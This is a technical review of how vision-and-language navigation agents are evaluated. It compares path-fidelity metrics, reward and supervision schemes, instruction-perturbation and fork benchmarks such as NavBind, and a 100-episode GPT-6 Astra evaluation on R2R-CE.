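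On R2R, where every reference path is a shortest path, the two agents succeeded in 41.1% and 40.8% of episodes in new buildings, and the fidelity-oriented agent's CLS was only slightly higher, at 50.9% to 47.4%. When only five tokens of the instruction were left, their CLS scores were within half a point of each other.

### Training with nDTW

Ilharco and colleagues' results on the same R4R validation set make the benefit look much smaller.

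| Experiment | Reward | SR | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Goal-oriented | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Jain and colleagues | Fidelity-oriented (CLS) | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Goal-oriented | 28.7% | 15.0% | 33.4% | 26.9% | 11.4% |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Fidelity-oriented (nDTW) | 28.5% | 21.4% | 35.4% | 30.4% | 12.6% |

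The gap in CLS shrinks from 14.2 points to 2.0 between the two papers, almost entirely because the goal-oriented agent improved. Its CLS rose by 13.0 points, while the fidelity-oriented agent's rose by 0.8. The new code and the penalty of 1 for failing are two known differences that could explain the improvement. Replacing CLS with nDTW in the reward can't explain it, because neither was part of the goal-oriented agent's reward. A goal-oriented agent can score far better on CLS than the first experiment suggested.

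The agent with the higher SPL also differs between the two papers. Jain and colleagues found a higher SPL for their goal-oriented agent and cited this as evidence that SPL is misleading on winding routes. Ilharco and colleagues found a higher SPL for the fidelity-oriented agent, but said this was only because its paths were closer in length to the reference paths.

That explanation seems incomplete. Dividing SPL by success rate gives the average SPL of successful episodes, which is 0.75 for the fidelity-oriented agent. An agent that followed every reference path exactly would average roughly 0.50 on R4R, so the fidelity-oriented agent's successful walks were more direct than a typical reference path. It may have succeeded mainly on the straighter routes or cut corners on the others. Neither trained agent followed these routes closely. The fidelity-oriented agent's successful episodes averaged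 44% nDTW, compared with 40% for the goal-oriented agent and about 30% for random walks.

The nDTW reward helped about as much on R2R as on R4R. On R2R, nDTW rose from 54.4% to 58.3%. If the reward had mainly taught the agent to follow detours, the gain should have been larger on R4R.

In both experiments, a fidelity-oriented reward improved agreement with the route with little or no loss of success. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Both results tables list one figure per agent with no spread over repeated training runs, and the 14-point improvement now looks more like the result of one weak goal-oriented agent than a typical benefit.

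### Guiding an agent back to the route

An agent can also learn from its own mistakes without rewards. With the DAgger method, the agent chooses its own moves while a program works out the correct next move from each position it reaches, and the agent learns to imitate the program's moves. Someone still has to define the correct move for an agent that has left the route.

Earlier systems commonly trained the agent to take the first move of the shortest path to the goal. Deng, Narasimhan and Russakovsky (2020) pointed out in *Evolving Graphical Planner* that this path may not match the instruction, in which case the agent learns to connect words with the wrong places. Their agent keeps a map of where it has been and can jump back to any earlier branch. During training, the correct choice is the point on the reference path that would bring the agent's whole path closest to the reference, as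 scored by a path-similarity measure. They therefore use this fidelity score to choose what the agent imitates, rather than as a reward.

In *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Raychaudhuri, Wani and colleagues (2021) used a simpler rule, in which the correct move at every step is towards the nearest waypoint on the reference path. They trained the same network with this rule and with the usual shortest-path rule, and tested both versions on R2R-CE in new buildings.

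| Training rule | SR | SPL | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | 29% | 27% | 50% | 24% |
| Head for the nearest waypoint | 35% | 31% | 54% | 29% |

Here the agent trained to stay on the route also reached the goal more often. Its advantage was largest in episodes where the reference path differed most from the shortest path, as expected if the rule works for the reason given. On the separate test set, however, both agents had a success rate of 28% and an SPL of 25%. The test server did not report nDTW, so whether fidelity improved there is unknown.

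Mixing the two rules during training did not help. The best mixture reached an nDTW of 53%, and every mixture had a lower success rate than the waypoint rule alone. On the English part of RxR-CE, the waypoint rule raised nDTW from 36% to at most 38%, but no agent succeeded in more than 10% of episodes, so this is weak evidence about competent agents.

The waypoint rule has a weakness that the results don't show. Raychaudhuri and colleagues define the nearest waypoint by distance in space, regardless of its place in the sequence. An agent that had walked 4 metres along the shortcut in the hall would be 2 metres from the bench, and the rule would send it there, skipping the clock and the statue. Adding more waypoints would not change this, because the bench would still be the nearest. The rule works best on routes whose later parts stay well away from the earlier ones.

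### Imitation in recent systems

Most recent systems start from a large pretrained model that handles both images and text. According to *ActiveVLN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), they are usually trained to imitate recorded routes, often followed by DAgger. Imitating a recorded route is itself a form of fidelity training, since the model is penalized for every move that differs from the recording, even if the move would also have led to the goal.

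*Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation with a filter based on arrival. Its model, RSI-Nav, writes an instruction for a recorded route and then tries to follow that instruction from the start. If it stops within 3 metres of the end with a high enough SPL, the instruction is added to the training data, paired with the original route. After this process, success on RxR-CE rose from 54.7% to 72.4% and nDTW from 62.4% to 70.6%.

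Li, Gu and colleagues take the higher nDTW as a sign that the model follows the described route better and doesn't just reach the goal another way. They may be right, but nDTW would also rise if the model got lost less often, and they don't report SDTW, which would help to separate the two explanations. Success rate and nDTW are only loosely connected in their table of other systems. AwareVLN succeeds in more episodes than DualVLN (67.6% against 61.4%) but has a lower nDTW (65.7% against 70.0%).

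The filter could also let through poor instructions. Suppose the recorded route is the long way round the hall. An instruction that led the model along that route, past the clock and the statue, would give an SPL of 0.33 and might fail the test. "Turn right and walk to the bench" would give an SPL of 1.00 and pass, and the model would then learn to take the long route when an instruction describes the short one.

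### The return of goal-oriented rewards

Reinforcement learning for navigation has revived since 2025, mostly through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training. The agent attempts the same instruction several times, and the update favours attempts with rewards above the group's average. Most of the rewards depend on the goal.

Zhang and colleagues first trained a model by imitation and then rewarded it for stopping within 3 metres of the goal, with more reward for stopping closer. Their printed formula multiplies by the distance to the goal, which would do the opposite, but their description makes the intention clear. Success on R2R-CE rose from 38.5% to 50.1%. They present the variety of the agent's routes as an advantage and show it reaching goals by paths quite unlike the recorded ones. In another example, though, the imitation-only model misses an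 instructed left turn around a brown couch, while the rewarded model passes the couch on the correct side. An agent often has to follow the directions to find the goal, so a reward for arriving can also improve how well it follows them.

They also tested a reward for route agreement, by moving part of the weight from success to nDTW.

| Weight on success : weight on nDTW | Navigation error | SR | SPL |
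|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 5.56 m | 48.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 : 1 | 5.49 m | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| 2 : 1 | 5.64 m | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 5.61 m | 44.4% | 40.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that too much emphasis on path similarity can hinder goal completion. Success fell by up to 3.7 points, compared with almost no drop in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment. But the table doesn't include nDTW, so readers can't tell whether the extra term made the agent follow the reference path more closely. SPL hardly changed while success fell, which means the successful walks became more direct. Closer following would also have this effect on R2R-CE, where the reference paths are close to the shortest ones. The same test on the indirect routes of RxR-CE would be more informative.

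Other recent systems compare the model's actions with recorded ones. *VLN-R1* replaces an all-or-nothing match with a graded reward. Zhang and colleagues list its success rate on R2R-CE as 24.9% before reinforcement learning and 30.2% after, a smaller gain than their own system's. This compares whole systems, so the reward may not explain the difference in gains. *WorldVLN* (2026), which covers drones, rewards both closeness to the expert's actions and finishing near the target. Its "reference reward" keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself and is unrelated to the reference path.

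*Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) goes furthest in the other direction, adding SPL to the reward to encourage shorter paths once its agent can reach the goal for a given instruction. This is harmless on R2R, but in the hall example it would train the agent that follows the route exactly to take the shortcut instead.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, argue that imitation leaves agents helpless once they stray, because they have practised only on correct routes. Their method, NavGRPO, uses this reward for each attempt:

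reward = arrival − 0.25 × (excess distance / shortest distance)

The arrival term is 1 at the goal, falls to 0.61 near the 3-metre threshold and is 0 beyond it. Excess distance is the distance the agent walked beyond the length of the shortest path. Unlike the 2019 goal-oriented rewards, this reward directly favours shortcuts.

On R2R in new buildings, NavGRPO raised the success rate of an existing system, ScaleVLN, from 79.4% to 81.9% and its SPL from 70.0% to 72.7%. Li, Wan and colleagues then forced both agents to begin with three moves that they considered least likely to be right. ScaleVLN's SPL fell to 47.8%, while NavGRPO's fell only to 62.7%. Their success rates stayed close, at 74.2% and 75.4%, so ScaleVLN still usually reached the goal, but by a longer route.

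The gains still depend on imitation. Without the initial stage of copying recorded routes, reinforcement learning reached a success rate of only 64.3%. NavGRPO also returns to the recorded route whenever all eight attempts at an instruction fail.

The reward determines what counts as a good recovery. Suppose the recovering agent in the hall has walked 6 metres the wrong way and come back to the start. It can now follow the whole instruction or go straight to the bench.

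| After returning to the start | NavGRPO reward | Ilharco fidelity-oriented reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the whole instruction | 0.00 | 1.43 |
| Go straight to the bench | 0.50 | 1.04 |

NavGRPO's reward favours abandoning the route. Following the instruction after the mistake earns no more than standing still at the start would have. The nDTW reward favours resuming the route, but returning to the start lowers nDTW slightly, from 0.15 to 0.12, because the extra position adds distance to the total. The agent therefore loses reward for turning round and earns it back only later, so an agent that discounts future reward heavily may learn to turn round less readily than it should.

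The agent in Li, Wan and colleagues' experiments could be recovering by returning to the route or by finding another way to the goal. The team forced mistakes only on R2R's direct routes and measured only arrival and path length. Repeating the test on indirect routes, with nDTW computed from the point where the agent regains control, would show which kind of recovery occurs.

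## Testing whether the instruction caused the route

Even an agent that returns to the reference path after a forced mistake may not do so because of the instruction. Path fidelity compares the agent's positions with those on the reference path, without using the instruction. Suppose an agent in the example hall always walks three 6-metre stretches, turning right between them, and then stops. It would visit the start, the clock, the statue and the bench in order, and its nDTW and SDTW would both be 1.00 whatever the instruction was.

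Real agents have less obvious habits. They may head for the widest doorway, keep moving in the same direction, or guess based on the routes most common in a dataset. To tell these habits from following the directions, an evaluator has to change the instruction and see whether the agent's moves change.

### Taking an input away

The bluntest test removes an input. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained versions of the R2R team's first network with zeros in place of the images, the instruction or both. Every version still received its previous move and the moves available to it. They trained the agent either by having it always make the recorded move while learning to predict it, or by letting it make its own moves and teaching it which move would have put it on the shortest path to the goal. These are the success rates on R2R.

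| Inputs | Recorded moves, familiar buildings | Recorded moves, new buildings | Own moves, familiar buildings | Own moves, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Images only | 21.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Instruction only | 23.0% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

With the first training method, the agent scored only 3 points lower in new buildings when the instruction was removed, and an agent with neither words nor images did about as well. Thomason and colleagues explain that the recorded moves are regular enough for an agent to memorise simple rules, such as never turning left immediately after turning right, or walking an average number of steps. With the second method, an agent without instructions still reached the goal in 30.6% of episodes in familiar buildings, about four fifths of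 the full agent's rate. Its success rate fell to 13.3% in new buildings, so it had probably learned where routes in the familiar ones tend to go.

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, removed only the images from two stronger agents. In new buildings, the blind version of the Speaker-Follower agent succeeded more often than the sighted one (31.7% against 29.0%), and the blind Self-Monitoring agent came within one percentage point of its sighted version. The navigation graph partly explains these results. If the instruction says to turn left at the couch and the graph has only one left turn, the agent doesn't need to see the couch. It can use "left" and ignore "couch", and a path-fidelity score still gives it full credit for both.

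These experiments show how much success a dataset allows without words or images. They are weaker evidence about any particular full agent, because an agent trained without an input has to rely on other cues and may behave quite differently. They are also old, and an agent that now succeeds in more than 80% of R2R episodes must be using some information from the words, since nothing else identifies the goal room. It could still be using little besides the description of the destination, which Jain and colleagues tested for by cutting instructions to their last five tokens.

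### Damaging or rewording the instruction

An evaluator can also keep the trained agent unchanged and alter only the instruction. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) did this with three agents that move through continuous space. On RxR routes, capitalising the important words changed success by at most 2%. Masking half the words reduced success by 12% for NaVid, 21% for Uni-NaVid and 28% for ETPNav. When all the words were masked, all three agents navigated almost at random.

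Poor results with masked instructions don't show that the agents were following the words, because a neural network can break down on input as strange as a string of mask symbols even if it made little use of ordinary instructions. The same doubt applies to Uni-NaVid, which was trained mostly in English and succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions and 12% with Hindi ones. The text clearly affects its behaviour, but these results can't show whether a particular phrase makes it take a particular corridor.

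An agent that ignored every word of the instruction would pass a rewording test, so the test is useful only for agents that have already been shown to respond to the instruction. Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction in four styles. The friendly and novice versions reduced success by 13% to 18% for NaVid and by 26% to 33% for ETPNav, and the professional and formal versions reduced it further. These drops show a weakness, since the route is supposed to stay the same when the instruction is reworded.

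Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, tested reworded instructions on a physical robot in a mock studio apartment. They gave half credit for reaching the first of two places in an instruction and full credit for reaching both. The robot averaged 100% over three runs on one instruction, to pass the lamp and the plants and stop at the bookshelf. It averaged 33% on a reworded version in the same room, which could mean one complete run and two failures, or two half-completed runs and one failure. They found the same tendency in their other rewordings, but they had only five original instructions.

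Wrong words are harder to interpret. In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) replaced words in R2R-CE instructions with plausible mistakes, such as "left" for "right" or "bathroom" for "bedroom". For BEVBert, then the leading agent on the continuous task, one wrong direction word reduced success by 18.64% in relative terms, one wrong object by 8.47% and one wrong room by 6.66%. With one mistake of each kind, success fell by 30.64%.

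Taioli and colleagues treat these drops as a lack of robustness, which is reasonable if the agent ought to notice the mistake and work round it. In a test of obedience, though, a drop could mean that the agent did follow the instruction, since following the wrong word exactly would usually lead it away from the goal. An agent that was merely confused by the word would usually miss the goal too. BEVBert kept more than four fifths of its successes after a direction was reversed. It may have ignored the word, found that the building didn't allow the wrong turn, or recovered with the help of later landmarks, and the success rate is the same in all three cases.

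Altering an instruction can leave it with no correct response. If the instruction in the hall told the agent to turn *left* at the clock and follow the windows to the statue, no route would satisfy it, because the windows and the statue are on the right. In *NAVBIND*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Taioli and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark's altered instructions may not describe a possible route, and they have no reference path, so a change in the agent's behaviour doesn't show that it followed the new words.

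Some altered instructions have a correct response. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes blocks around a table, Anwar and colleagues changed an instruction to push a block right into one to push it left, and the arm still pushed it right. They also changed the final destination in some of the apartment instructions, although Sun and colleagues describe the navigation test as leaving the goal unchanged. The robot did better than its average on those instructions, so its trouble with rewording didn't mean it ignored changes of destination.

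In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent report that an object isn't there, so it has a correct response when the target is missing. They took instructions to find an object in a named room and made a second version of each, naming a plausible object that the room doesn't contain. Both versions have the same starting point and room. An agent that ignores the object's name will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. This pairing is an improvement, but it tests whether the agent attends to the target, and the instructions mostly don't describe a route.

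### Testing one skill at a time

Judging agents by whole episodes also makes it hard to tell which words mattered, because one early mistake can ruin the rest of the episode. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, suggest that this is a weakness of two earlier studies that masked words and reached different conclusions about how much agents rely on object names. Their method examines a single decision instead.

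They used the timing data in RxR to cut each route and its instruction at the same point. They then forced an agent called HAMT along the shortened route and recorded how likely it was to make each possible next move. They repeated the walk with a short phrase added to the instruction, such as "Turn right and walk forward". The agent had seen and done the same things in both runs, so only the extra phrase could have caused any difference in those likelihoods.

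HAMT responded clearly to simple commands. It stopped with an average probability of 0.72 when the instruction ended by telling it to stop and 0.65 when the instruction ended without saying so. Both were well above its probability of stopping when the instruction went on to describe another move. For turns, Yang and colleagues used only places with at least one exit in the named direction and at least two in other directions, so that the agent always had other exits to choose from. When the instruction gave no direction, HAMT mostly stopped or continued roughly straight ahead. Naming a direction made it stop much less often and shifted its choices towards that side.

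The agent still assigned some probability to going forward even when the phrase named another direction. In the training routes, about a third of all moves continue within 15 degrees of the previous heading, and the agent had evidently learned this pattern. The added phrases had only a modest effect when they told the agent to walk towards a particular object or room, which is worrying because route instructions depend heavily on landmarks.

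*Navigating the Nuances* (2024) also uses short instructions that people refined. According to Sun and colleagues, it includes pairs of instructions that start from the same place and differ only in the word "left" or "right". Both studies test agents on the navigation graph with short, clean commands. An agent that can follow "turn right" as a single command may still lose its place halfway through a paragraph of directions.

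### Two instructions at one fork

NavBind, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same idea to full instructions and to agents that move in small steps. It looks for places where two recorded routes run together for a while and then part. Each context is built like this:

1. Find two R2R-CE or RxR-CE routes in one building that share a stretch leading to a fork and then take different branches. The shared stretch ensures that an agent arrives facing the same way on either route.
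2. Use existing annotations, which match phrases to parts of the route, to split each instruction at the fork into a completed part and a remaining part.
3. Keep the completed part of one instruction and attach each of the two remaining parts in turn. The resulting instructions describe the same walk up to the fork and different branches after it.
4. Replay the recorded walk to the fork, so that the agent has the same position, view and history under both instructions.
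5. Record the correct next moves for each branch, up to four. Keep the context only if the two sets of moves differ.

Each pair of routes can supply two contexts, because the agent can arrive with the history of either route. Sun and colleagues got 3,252 contexts from 1,648 pairs.

The design controls for two other explanations of a high nDTW, the building's appearance and the agent's momentum. These are the same under the two instructions, so neither can make the agent more likely to take a given branch under one instruction than under the other. Both branches are also walkable and have known correct moves, unlike a route with a randomly reversed direction.

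### One fork worked through

At one of the forks, the agent can turn left or carry on up some stairs. Suppose the correct first move is a left turn for the left branch and a step forward for the stairs, and that the agent gives these moves the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Remaining instruction | Probability of turning left | Probability of stepping forward |
|---|---|---|
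| Turn left | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Go up the stairs | 0.20 | 0.75 |

NavBind measures how much likelier each branch's moves become under the matching instruction:

gain for a branch = average log-probability of its moves under its own instruction − the same average under the other instruction

The gain for the left branch is ln(0.30) − ln(0.20), or 0.41. For the stairs it is ln(0.75) − ln(0.60), or 0.22. The mean is 0.31, so the correct move is about 37% more likely with the matching instruction. For longer sequences, the average covers all the moves, and each move is scored as though the agent had made the earlier ones correctly.

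Both gains are positive, so this fork counts towards the percentage that Sun and colleagues call Both+. But the top row shows that an agent that has just read "Turn left" is still twice as likely to step forward as to turn left, and if it takes the most likely move it will go up the stairs. Both+ shows that the instruction shifts the agent's probabilities in the right direction, but the shift may be too small to change where the agent goes.

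### What the four models did

Sun and colleagues tested four models that turn images and text directly into moves. The success rates below are the published RxR-CE results for new buildings.

| Model | Success rate | Same moves under both instructions | Mean gain | Both+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.79% | 0.013 | 29.15% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.49% | 0.441 | 70.60% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.41% | 0.836 | 80.38% |
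| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.75% | 0.364 | 72.88% |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate, but its moves barely change when the instruction changes. It produced identical moves in 85.79% of contexts. The correct moves always differ between the two instructions, so it could have been fully right under both in at most 14.21% of contexts. The matching instruction made the correct moves only about 1.3% more likely on average, whereas for StreamVLN it made them 2.3 times as likely.

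Uni-NaVid's Both+ score of 29.15% is just above the 25% that Sun and colleagues give as a chance level. That level assumes the two gains are independent, which they probably aren't. If the only choices were left and forward, whatever one move gained the other would lose, so the two gains would always have the same sign and chance would be 50%. Real sequences are not this simple, and the true chance level is uncertain. I would not read Uni-NaVid's score as evidence that it follows the words at forks. The other three scores are well above both 25% and 50%.

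FutureNav and StreamVLN have almost the same success rate, but StreamVLN leads by about 10 points on Both+ and has nearly twice the mean gain. This comparison calls for some caution because Sun and colleagues had to score the two models in slightly different ways. StreamVLN plans several moves from one view, while FutureNav takes a new view after every move. The gap between StreamVLN and Uni-NaVid, which also plans several moves at once, is much larger.

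FutureNav also changed its moves more often than StreamVLN did, despite its smaller gains. A further test helps explain why. Sun and colleagues kept the remaining instruction and the correct moves fixed, and changed only the walk that had brought the agent to the fork and the words describing that walk. Ideally, the agent's next moves would stay the same.

| Model | Moves changed with the remaining instruction | Moves changed with the earlier walk |
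|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 68% | 49% |
| FutureNav | 75% | 72% |
| JanusVLN | 69% | 75% |

JanusVLN's moves changed more often when the earlier walk changed than when the instruction did, although only the instruction should have mattered. Much of the apparent responsiveness of JanusVLN and FutureNav may therefore be general instability. An evaluator who counted only changes in behaviour would have ranked FutureNav first.

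StreamVLN's mean gain also varied with the kind of fork. It was 1.01 when the choice was between left and right, but 0.74 between forward and left and 0.84 between forward and right. This fits the tendency to go forward that Yang and colleagues found in HAMT. The gain was also somewhat smaller when the agent had already completed a long stretch of instruction. It was 0.77 for the longest third of contexts, compared with 0.89 for the shortest third.

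### How far the fork results reach

Four moves cover at most one metre with the usual R2R-CE step, so an agent that hesitates at the fork and then takes the correct branch may score badly, while one that starts correctly and turns back a metre later may score well. The models also use different step sizes, so four moves take some of them further than others.

Of the 3,252 contexts, at least 2,367 use routes from the training data and only 385 use routes from the validation set of new buildings. The success rates in the table, however, are all for new buildings. StreamVLN predicted the correct moves better with an original instruction than with a recombined one, and the difference was about twice as large on training routes. Sun and colleagues think the model may have partly memorised the original pairings. Some recombined instructions may also read awkwardly at the join, as R4R's do.

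The results from these four models show that a good success rate doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to the words at a fork. But four models are too few to establish how success and instruction-following are related in general, especially when their success rates are within 5 points of each other. Sun and colleagues didn't compare their results with nDTW, so it is still unknown how well path fidelity predicts this response.

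### A minimal test

An evaluator can run a simpler version that records which branch the agent takes. It needs no access to the agent's probabilities.

1. Collect forks in buildings the agent has not trained in, using pairs of reference paths that share a stretch and then separate. Read the joined instructions and discard any that a person couldn't follow.
2. Start the agent at the beginning with the first full instruction and force it along the recorded path to the fork. Then let it move freely until it is clearly on one branch, for example 3 metres along.
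3. Do the same with the second instruction, from the beginning, so that nothing remains in the agent's memory from the first.
4. Count the forks at which the agent took the correct branch both times.
5. Repeat some runs with an unchanged instruction to see how much the agent varies by chance, and with a reworded one to see whether it still takes the same branch.

The 25% chance level is valid here. If an agent ignores the remaining words and takes the left branch with probability p, it is right under both instructions with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25. An agent that always takes the same branch scores 0. With 100 independent forks, an agent that ignored the words would score above 35% only about once in a hundred tests. Forks in the same building are not fully independent, so the evaluator should spread them over as many buildings as possible. The evaluator should also report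 left-or-right forks separately from those where one branch goes straight on.

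## Reporting scores and reading published results

A fork test requires access to the agent. Readers of a paper usually have only a table of scores, so what they can learn depends on which measures the researchers reported.

### What recent papers report

In 2020 the RxR team recommended nDTW and SDTW as the main measures for their routes. *ABot-N0* (2026), a technical report on a model for five kinds of navigation, describes RxR-CE as a benchmark of long path descriptions but reports only navigation error, success rate and SPL for it. *SpaceVLN* (Deng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) names success rate and SPL as its primary measures on both continuous benchmarks, and adds navigation error and oracle success. *HarnessVLN* (Chen, Che and colleagues, 2026) and *NAVIDA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) include nDTW for RxR-CE but not for R2R-CE.

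| System | Year | nDTW on RxR-CE | SDTW on RxR-CE | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-N0 | 2026 | no | no | *ABot-N0* |
| SpaceVLN | 2026 | no | no | Deng and colleagues |
| HarnessVLN | 2026 | yes | no | Chen and colleagues |
| NAVIDA | 2026 | yes | no | Zhu and colleagues |
| RSI-Nav | 2026 | yes | no | Li, Gu and colleagues |
| P3Nav | 2026 | yes | yes | Li, Chen and colleagues |
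| InternVLA-N1 | 2025 | yes | not listed | Chen and colleagues |
| HSGM | 2026 | yes | not listed | Chen and colleagues |
| NaVILA | 2025 | yes | not listed | Zhu and colleagues |
| StreamVLN | 2025 | yes | not listed | Zhu and colleagues |

The last four entries come from other teams' comparison tables. These tables are fair evidence that a system has an nDTW score if they list one, but only weak evidence that it has none if they don't.

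These ten systems are a small, unsystematic sample, but they suggest that papers now often report nDTW as an extra column on RxR-CE and rarely report SDTW, which Ilharco and colleagues hoped would become the single summary measure. On R2R-CE, the first four papers in the table report neither. The headline claims are also about reaching the goal, and the abstract of *HarnessVLN* gives only success rates. A July 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues defines the task's objective as reaching the target. It explains nDTW and SDTW but charts progress on R2R and R2R-CE using only SR and SPL. Path fidelity has therefore lasted as a supplementary measure, but papers rarely use it to decide which system to present as the best.

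The extra column can change how a result looks. On RxR-CE, HarnessVLN succeeds in 51.4% of episodes and HSGM, an earlier system, in 41.8%. Their nDTW scores are almost the same, at 55.6% and 54.9%. In the four RxR-CE systems compared earlier, successful episodes scored 44 to 58 points higher on nDTW than failed ones. Turning 9.6% of episodes from failures into successes should have raised average nDTW by about 4 to 6 points. It rose by only 0.7, so HarnessVLN probably follows the route somewhat less closely than HSGM in successful episodes, failed episodes or both.

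SPL can't replace a missing nDTW, because agents that take different routes can have the same SPL. On RxR-CE, ABot-N0 has a success rate of 69.3% and an SPL of 60.0%, so its successful episodes average an SPL of 0.87. A perfect follower would average roughly 0.78 on RxR's routes. ABot-N0's average might be higher because it takes shortcuts, because it follows the route but stops early, or because it succeeds mostly on the more direct routes. The published averages are consistent with all three explanations. For example, an agent that follows an average 14.9-metre route exactly but stops 1.5 metres early walks 13.4 metres. The shortest path is about 11.7 metres, so its SPL is also 0.87. With points every 0.25 metres, its nDTW would be about 0.97, while an agent that cut corners could have a much lower nDTW.

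ABot-N0 does report where the model walked, but for a different task, in which the model is given coordinates and no route. There, 85.1% of the distance it covered was on permitted surfaces such as pavements, compared with 36.1% for the best earlier system. This measure requires a map of where the agent may go, but no reference path.

### GPT-6 Astra on 100 episodes

*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* is more useful than most recent papers for studying path fidelity, because it reports nDTW separately for successful episodes. The researchers gave OpenAI's general-purpose model two simulator commands, one to get the current camera image and one to carry out a list of moves. The model had no map, depth sensor or coordinates. An episode ended when the model stopped, or after 500 actions or 40 minutes.

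The team ran the same 100 R2R-CE episodes three times at each of two reasoning settings. These are the averages.

| Reasoning setting | SR | SPL | nDTW | Oracle success | Navigation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75.7% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 80.7% | 3.0 m |
| Ultra (highest) | 81.3% | 71.5% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 2.9 m |

At the highest setting, 244 of the 300 attempts succeeded. Their median nDTW was just over 90%, which under the usual formula with a 3-metre threshold means a total mismatch of about 0.3 metres per reference point. The 22 successes that scored below 50% had a mismatch of more than 2 metres per point. If success required an nDTW of at least 50% as well as arrival, the success rate would fall from 81.3% to 74.0%. Such a cut-off is arbitrary, and a paper that used one would need to call the result something other than success rate.

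The paper doesn't give SDTW, and the median alone isn't enough to calculate it. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that failed episodes averaged 20% to 40% nDTW, about what the RxR-CE systems scored. Successful episodes would then have averaged 82% to 86%, giving an SDTW of 67% to 70%. The average for successful episodes is lower than the median because a minority of them scored very badly.

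Results for two small groups of instructions also show why both measures are needed. The model succeeded 95.2% of the time on 14 tasks that required picking a target by its order or position, such as the second room, and 74.4% of the time on 13 tasks that required using a landmark, such as a doorway to the left of something. The two groups' nDTW scores were only 2 points apart, at 75.9% and 73.9%. The successes in the first group can't have averaged more than about 80% nDTW, so the model reached those goals reliably but often not by the most direct way. With so few tasks, the difference in success may be mostly chance.

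### Episode 42

Episode 42 in the first run was one of the 22 successes with a low nDTW. Its instruction leads from a kitchen through a small living area to the bedroom on the left. The model entered a bedroom, then checked whether its route matched the order of places in the instruction. It went back to the kitchen, walked along the inner aisle, crossed the small living area and entered the bedroom on the left, where it stopped 0.7 metres from the goal.

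This walk had an nDTW of 27.5%. Its SPL was 41.2%, so the model covered about 2.4 times the shortest distance. The model had turned back to follow the directions, much like the recovering agent in the hall. A long mistake keeps nDTW low even if the agent then follows the route correctly, so a reader who saw only the nDTW might conclude that the model had ignored the directions and found the bedroom by itself.

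Many of the other low scores probably have a similar cause. The team identified 44 attempts in which the model reported a wrong route or trouble moving forward and then changed what it was doing, and camera images supported this. Of these attempts, 23 succeeded (10 in the first run, 6 in the second and 7 in the third). The median nDTW of these successes was at most 44.3% in every run, so at least half of them in each run scored below 50%. They therefore include at least 12 of the 22 low-scoring successes.

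The model's own account of a walk is weaker evidence than its movements. In episode 513, it reported that it had arrived after seeing a fireplace and pale seating like those in the instruction, but it was 14.5 metres from the goal. In episode 42, the images and recorded moves show that it went back, but the reason comes only from its account.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

The 244 successes come from 100 tasks, so they are not independent. The success rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the three runs at the highest setting. This measures how much the model's results vary on these tasks, but not how much they would change with different tasks. For 100 independent tasks and a success rate of 81.3%, the standard error of a single run would be nearly 4 points. It could be larger here because the tasks share a few buildings.

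Repeating the runs is still valuable because a single run would not have shown which failures were persistent. Over all six runs at the two settings, the model succeeded every time on 62 tasks, failed every time on 8 and had mixed results on the other 30.

The paper compares the model's 81.3% with 72.1% for the best trained system, but the second figure covers all 1,839 episodes in new buildings. The team acknowledges that this comparison is not strictly fair. Chen and colleagues tested HarnessVLN on both the full set and a standard 100-episode subset, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters. Success was similar, at 59.6% on the full set and 58.0% on the subset, but SPL was 43.6% on the full set and 35.8% on the subset. The Astra paper says the subset covers 10 buildings, while Chen and colleagues say it covers 11.

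All of these tasks use R2R's direct routes, so the result doesn't show how faithfully the model would follow an indirect one. The team plans to test the model on RxR-CE. They also don't know what data OpenAI trained it on, so they can't rule out that it had seen navigation data.

### Formulas and figures that change in print

Papers can use the name "navigation error" for different calculations. In their survey, Wang and colleagues define it as straight-line distance and use it in their formulas for success. *ABot-N0* and the Astra paper use walking distance, as the original benchmarks do. Under the survey's formulas, an agent that stopped near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall could count as successful. Readers who write scoring code from those formulas could therefore get a higher success rate than the official code gives.

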